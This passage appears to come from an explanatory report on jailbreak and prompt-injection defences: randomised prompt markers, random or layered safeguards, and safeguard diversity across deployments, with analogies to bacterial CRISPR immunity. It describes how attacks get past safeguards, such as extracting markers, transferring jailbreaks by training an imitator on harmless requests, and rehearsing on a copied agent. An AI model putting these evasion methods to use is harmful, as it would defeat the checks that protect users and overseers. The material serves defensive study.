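Attackers can use a leaked marker for as long as it stays on the list. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, therefore generated a new pair of markers for every request, with about 8 × 10²⁸ possibilities for each marker. Attackers then have almost no chance of guessing a marker, and a leaked one is useless by the next request.

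On a Llama 3.3 model, an attack that combined disguised spelling with a sense of urgency succeeded in 88 of 100 tries with the fixed list of markers and 38 of 100 with new markers. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same attack's successes fell only from 45 to 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the Llama model, the success rate of an attack that split its instruction into pieces fell from 87% with the fixed list to 13% with new markers, in 30 tries each.

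Unpredictability may not explain these improvements. Both attacks were fixed texts, and neither made the model reveal a marker from the list or a new one, so the attacker had no leaked markers to exploit. Unlike many markers on the list, the new ones were also long and had explicit "begin" and "end" labels, which Wang and colleagues had found to be features of the most effective markers. To find out how much the randomness contributed, someone would have to test a single, secret marker in the new format.

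The results on leaks are better evidence for changing the markers. One attack got the model to reveal its markers in 47% of tries when they came from the list, and never when they were new. Another asked the model to repeat its markers, which worked every time in both versions. An attacker could save markers from the list and use them later, but new markers would be out of date at once.

Changing the markers added only a few millionths of a second per request and did not lower the quality of answers to 100 harmless requests. It is less useful against jailbreaks, because the harmful request comes from the user and the attacker doesn't need to escape from any markers. Lucas and colleagues note that adaptive testing, in which attackers design their attacks around a particular defence, has broken many published defences that initially looked strong.

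### When randomising beats layering

In the three-safeguard example, layering the safeguards, so that a flag from any one of them blocks the request, stops every attack. It refuses about two more legitimate requests in every hundred than the lottery does. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a false refusal, layering is better than the lottery when more than about one request in 17,000 is an attack. Where a majority vote works as well as it does in the table, the lottery is no better than the vote at stopping attacks or avoiding false refusals.

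The lottery's remaining advantage is that it runs only one safeguard per request. Xu and colleagues warn that running a model several times for a defence can multiply the computing needed to answer and slow the system. Some safeguards are also hard to combine. If the three safeguards were differently trained versions of a large model, running all of them would roughly triple the computing needed. Developers can save computing in other ways, though, as Anthropic does by using a small classifier to decide which exchanges a larger one should check.

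Choosing safeguards at random works better than layering them when running them all together is impractical, their weaknesses differ, and attackers can't try many times. Attackers can often make many attempts on public chatbots, because they can open new accounts and share what works. Random selection makes more sense in a system that only approved users can access, where a few blocked requests would prompt someone to investigate.

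Random checks can also make attackers more likely to be caught the more often they attack. Suppose a developer runs its usual safeguards on everything and picks 10% of conversations at random for a slower, more thorough review. Someone who has 50 harmful conversations has a 99.5% chance that the developer reviews at least one of them. If the review recognises the harm, the developer can close the account and patch the safeguard. The review may come too late to prevent the first success, so random checks suit harms that build up over many requests better than those where a single answer is enough.

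## Does using different safeguards in different places limit attacks?

Using different safeguards in different places makes an attack less likely to work everywhere but more likely to work somewhere. This helps against attacks that have to spread widely, but it can do harm when the attacker needs only one success. The benefit is also reduced because AI models from different makers seem to share many of their weaknesses.

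### What counts as a place?

On a petri dish, a place is a patch of agar. For AI, a place could be anything that can have its own safeguard, including an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser.

| Place | What can vary | How an attack reaches the next place |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Refusal training | A user copies the prompt |
| Provider | Models, classifiers and rules | A user opens an account with another company |
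| Account | Settings, or which safeguard the developer draws | A user passes the prompt on or opens another account |
| Agent | Model, instructions and permissions | One agent's output becomes another agent's input |

In the spatial models, a bacterium is as strong in a new site as in its old one, so how far a type can spread depends only on its mobility. For a jailbreak to spread, people have to share it and it has to transfer, which means working against a model or safeguard it was not developed on. A prompt that works on only one model has therefore hardly spread, even if people share it widely and quickly.

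Sharing jailbreaks online is more like the long-range shortcuts described earlier than like a grid, because someone who reads one in a forum can try it on any public model within minutes. Agents may be more like a grid if each one exchanges messages with only a few others.

We can't apply the numerical value of the critical mobility to jailbreaks in either case, because they have no obvious equivalent of the grid's area or of a generation.

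### One attack on five deployments

Suppose five companies each run an AI system, and a new attack has a 10% chance of breaking any given one. If all five use the same safeguard, the attack breaks all or none. If their safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance that all five break is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

| | Same safeguard | Partly shared weaknesses | Independent safeguards |
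|---|---|---|---|
| At least one system breaks | 10% | 25% | 41% |
| Three or more break | 10% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| All five break | 10% | 5% | 0.001% |

In the middle column, half of all attacks affect the five systems identically, and the other half affect each one independently. Using different safeguards stops the systems from failing together, but the average number of broken systems is still 0.5 in every column.

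Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one of the five systems to answer, so independent safeguards make success about four times as likely as a shared safeguard would. But independent safeguards can limit a prompt injection that spreads from agent to agent. Suppose each compromised agent sends the injection to three others. If all the agents share a safeguard, an injection that compromises the first will compromise every agent it reaches. If each agent instead has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, each compromised agent compromises 0.3 others on average, and the injection compromises about 1.4 agents in total, including the first. Even independent safeguards would not contain the injection if each compromised agent sent it to more than ten others.

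Variety also helps less against attackers who have many attacks. If five systems share a safeguard, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent attacks breaks it, and therefore all five systems. If the safeguards are independent, each system has an 88% chance of being broken by at least one attack, so the chance that all five are broken is about 52%. The attackers may then need a different attack for each system.

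Real systems lie somewhere between the two extremes. For two systems that the same attack breaks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that it breaks both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. At 10% each, this is 1% if ρ is 0, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5 and 10% if ρ is 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), who use this formula in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that people who recommend combining safeguards usually assume a low correlation because the safeguards look different, without measuring it.

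### How well do jailbreaks transfer?

Some early jailbreaks transferred well between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites prompts developed on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, that succeeded over 45% of the time on the much larger Claude 1 and GPT-4, and over 85% on GPT-3.5.

More recent attacks can be more specialised. In an early training run for GPT-Red, OpenAI trained one attacker against nine defending models that did not change. Attacks that had worked on one model did not always work when OpenAI tried them on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to search for each model's own weaknesses.

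That supports using varied safeguards, but variety might also teach human attackers to adapt. Attackers that trained against a single defender had often settled on one kind of attack, whereas GPT-Red faced several different defenders and learned to probe each one and adjust. Some of its attacks also worked against many models, and text that imitates a model's own reasoning did so reliably.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict when a jailbreak transfers from one model to another. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and compared every pair of models. They also gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts, and counted two models as similar if their internal representations grouped the same prompts together. In the most similar pairs, a jailbreak that was strong on one model was always likely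 to work on the other. In less similar pairs, that likelihood varied.

An attacker can reduce the difference between two models by training one to imitate the other, whereas distance on a petri dish is fixed. For each of three pairs of models from different families, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. In all three, jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original. Because the training used only harmless requests, an attacker could prepare this way without sending the target anything suspicious.

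An exact copy is even more useful to an attacker. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a simulation of the AI agent that runs its office vending machine and three goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three against the real agent. If thousands of shops ran the same agent with the same safeguard, anyone with access to one could practise on it before attacking the rest.

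### How different do two models have to be?

A developer could create variety by training the same model several times. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that how much this helps depends on which part of the training the developer repeats. They started with 75 small models, three for each of 25 collections of training text. Each had gone through its own pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, and tested the resulting 150 models 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

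| What differs between two models | Correlation in how often each prompt works | Prompts that reliably break one and also reliably break the other | Success of the first model's strongest prompts on the second, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93% |
| Pretraining run and text | 0.779 | 58.7% | 92% |

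("Reliably" means at least nine times in ten, and the strongest prompts are the top tenth.)

Repeating the pretraining, even on the same text, produces much more variety than repeating only the safety training, which produces almost none, but it costs far more. When two models came from different pretraining runs, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when just the safety training differed.

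The last column is less encouraging for defenders, because an attacker's strongest prompts lost only about 7% of their effect when used on a model from another pretraining run. The ranking of attacks changed a lot, but most of the strongest ones still worked.

These models were tiny by commercial standards, with a billion parameters at most, and they were easy to break. After a correction for the judge's mistakes, the average jailbreak prompt worked about 28% of the time. Models that resist nearly all jailbreaks might have fewer weaknesses in common, or their few remaining weaknesses might be the ones all models share.

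### Different makers, similar mistakes

Buying models from different companies may provide less variety than buyers expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong answers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Wrong answers to exam questions are different from failures to refuse, but if jailbreaks follow the same trend, variety between providers will shrink as models improve.

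Classifiers from different makers can share weaknesses too. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tested attack prompts, written with the help of an open Llama model, on two classifiers from Meta and two from OpenAI. The prompts got past them about 82% of the time on average.

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards around one model, including a classifier, filters for odd-looking text and probes that read the model's internal activity. An automated attack designed new prompts for each safeguard separately, trying to get answers to the same 100 harmful requests. For each pair of safeguards, the team measured the correlation between the attack's successes across those requests. As a baseline, they also ran the attack repeatedly with no safeguard, and the successes in those runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Much of the overlap arose because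 some requests are easier to get answered whatever the safeguard.

Attackers who redesign their prompts for each place may therefore succeed with the same requests everywhere, even if no prompt that works in one place works in another. Varying the safeguards protects better against people who only copy other people's prompts.

How well a safeguard worked also depended on the attack. The classifier cut the first attack's success rate across requests from 74% to 3%, but a second kind of attack, which used far fewer tries, still succeeded 19% of the time. So a mixture of safeguards may be diverse against one attacker but not against another.

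Some providers have clearly stronger safeguards than others. In August 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show some providers to be stronger overall, rather than each being weak to different attacks. This favours attackers who need only one success, because they can go to the weakest provider whose model is capable enough to help.

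### Bacteria that remember different parts of a virus

The closest biological test of varied safeguards comes from CRISPR, an immune system that many bacteria have. A bacterium stores short pieces of a virus's DNA and uses them to recognise and destroy the virus when it returns. The virus can often escape by mutating the DNA that matches the stored piece. But another bacterium may have stored a different piece and will still recognise the mutant.

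In *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016) first let a virus infect bacteria with and without a working CRISPR system. The virus was gone after 5 days in the bacteria with working CRISPR, but lasted all 30 days of the experiment in the bacteria without it. This surprised the team, since a single mutation is enough for the virus to escape CRISPR.

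They suspected that variety protected the bacteria, so they isolated 48 immune clones and grew them either alone or in equal mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or 48. Each population shared its tube with bacteria that resisted the virus through altered surfaces instead. The team added a billion virus particles and followed the populations for three days.

When the immune bacteria were all one clone, virus levels stayed high in 44 of 48 populations, and in 43 of them the virus evolved to overcome the immunity within two days. Escape became rarer as the number of clones rose. The team found no escaped virus in the mixtures of 24 and 48 clones. In the mixture of 48, the virus died out quickly every time.

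The team compared each mixture with the best of its clones grown alone, and the mixtures did better. The variety itself therefore helped, beyond the greater chance that a large mixture would contain one of the five clones whose defenses the virus never overcame.

Variety failed against one kind of virus, which carried a gene that blocks the CRISPR system itself. This virus persisted however many clones there were, because the clones stored different pieces of DNA but relied on the same machinery to use them. A jailbreak that disables something all the safeguards depend on would have the same advantage.

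In the rock-paper-scissors experiments, spatial separation kept all the competitors alive. In the experiment with the virus, variety among the hosts drove the virus extinct, which is what a defender would want. This happened in tubes of liquid, where the clones had no separate territories, so the benefit came from having different defences together and didn't require keeping them in different places.

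Using different safeguards may limit attacks only if the variety among them reaches a threshold. In *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems*, Chabas, Müller and colleagues (2022) simulated viral outbreaks among bacteria. When bacteria stored a piece of the virus in fewer than about one infection in 100,000, their defenses varied too little and the virus always survived. Somewhat above that rate, the virus always died out. The threshold was higher for viruses that mutated faster.

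The virus can also take a long time to go extinct. Westra and Levin (2020), in *It is unclear how important CRISPR-Cas systems are for protecting natural populations*, describe laboratory experiments with another species in which bacteria and virus kept adapting to each other for an extended period before the virus died out. They also stress that nobody knows how often CRISPR protects bacteria outside the laboratory.

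### When partial protection helps the virus adapt

Protecting only some hosts can make a virus more likely to evolve an escape. Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations*. They mixed vulnerable bacteria with one resistant clone in proportions from 0% to 100%, with 96 populations for each mixture, and repeated this with eight different clones. Viruses that escaped the resistance appeared most often at intermediate proportions.

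If few hosts are resistant, a mutant virus that can infect them has little advantage. If nearly all are resistant, the original virus can hardly reproduce, so it produces few mutants. At intermediate levels of resistance, the virus has enough susceptible hosts to multiply in, and there are enough resistant hosts to give those mutants an advantage.

A developer who introduces a new safeguard on half of its systems might create similar conditions. Attackers could keep attacking the unprotected half while having a good reason to beat the new safeguard. The parallel is only partial, because a virus has to reproduce to mutate, whereas people can keep inventing attacks even when every old one fails.

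The team also kept half the hosts resistant and divided that half among one, two, four or eight clones. The virus always spread, because the other half was vulnerable, but it evolved to escape the resistance less often as the number of clones rose.

If a host can carry two defences at once, that works even better. In *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, Gandon, Guillemet and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of distributing two defences among bacteria. In each population, 90% of the bacteria were resistant. In the first arrangement, half of the resistant bacteria had defence A and half had defence B. In the second, all of them had both. In the third, half had both and the rest had only one.

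A virus needs two mutations at once when every resistant host has both defences. If each mutation has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of both is one in a trillion. But when some hosts have only one defence, a virus with one mutation can multiply in them and acquire the second later. In the experiment, escape was rarest when every resistant bacterium had both defences, and viruses that could beat both were most common when each resistant bacterium had only one.

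Using different safeguards in different places may help attackers. If one company uses only safeguard A and another only safeguard B, attackers can learn to beat each separately and then try the combination on a company that uses both. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 attack that defeated a series of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another. The bacterial results support using both safeguards everywhere, if the false refusals and computing costs are acceptable.

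### Why neighbours should differ

How hosts are arranged matters as well as how many kinds there are. In the 2018 study, Chabas and colleagues worked out how many new infections each infection causes at the start of an outbreak:

R = R₀(1 − c)ⁱ × [φ + (1 − φ)(1 − f + f·i/n)].

R₀ is the number of new infections if every host is vulnerable, f is the share of resistant hosts, n is the number of equally common kinds of resistance, and i is the number of kinds the virus can beat. Each escape mutation reduces the virus's reproduction by a fraction c. Clustering is measured by φ, the chance that a virus leaving one host lands on another of the same type instead of a host picked at random. The virus can keep spreading only if R is above 1.

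In one of the team's examples, R₀ is 2.5, c is 5% and 88% of hosts are resistant. The table gives R for a virus that has evolved to overcome one kind of resistance.

| Kinds of resistance | No clustering | φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 1.09 |

Four kinds of resistance are enough to stop this virus when there is no clustering, but even eight are not enough with moderate clustering, because the virus keeps reaching hosts with the same resistance as the one it just infected.

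The same reasoning could apply to prompt injections that spread between agents. Suppose each company chooses a different safeguard but uses it for all of its own agents, which mostly message one another. Safeguards would vary across the industry, but an injection that breaks one agent could still spread to the rest of the company's agents. Varying the safeguards within each company would do more to limit the spread, particularly between agents that often exchange messages.

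Even if this ended an outbreak, a saved copy of the injection could start another once a large enough group of identical agents appeared, so the injection would not be extinct as the virus was.
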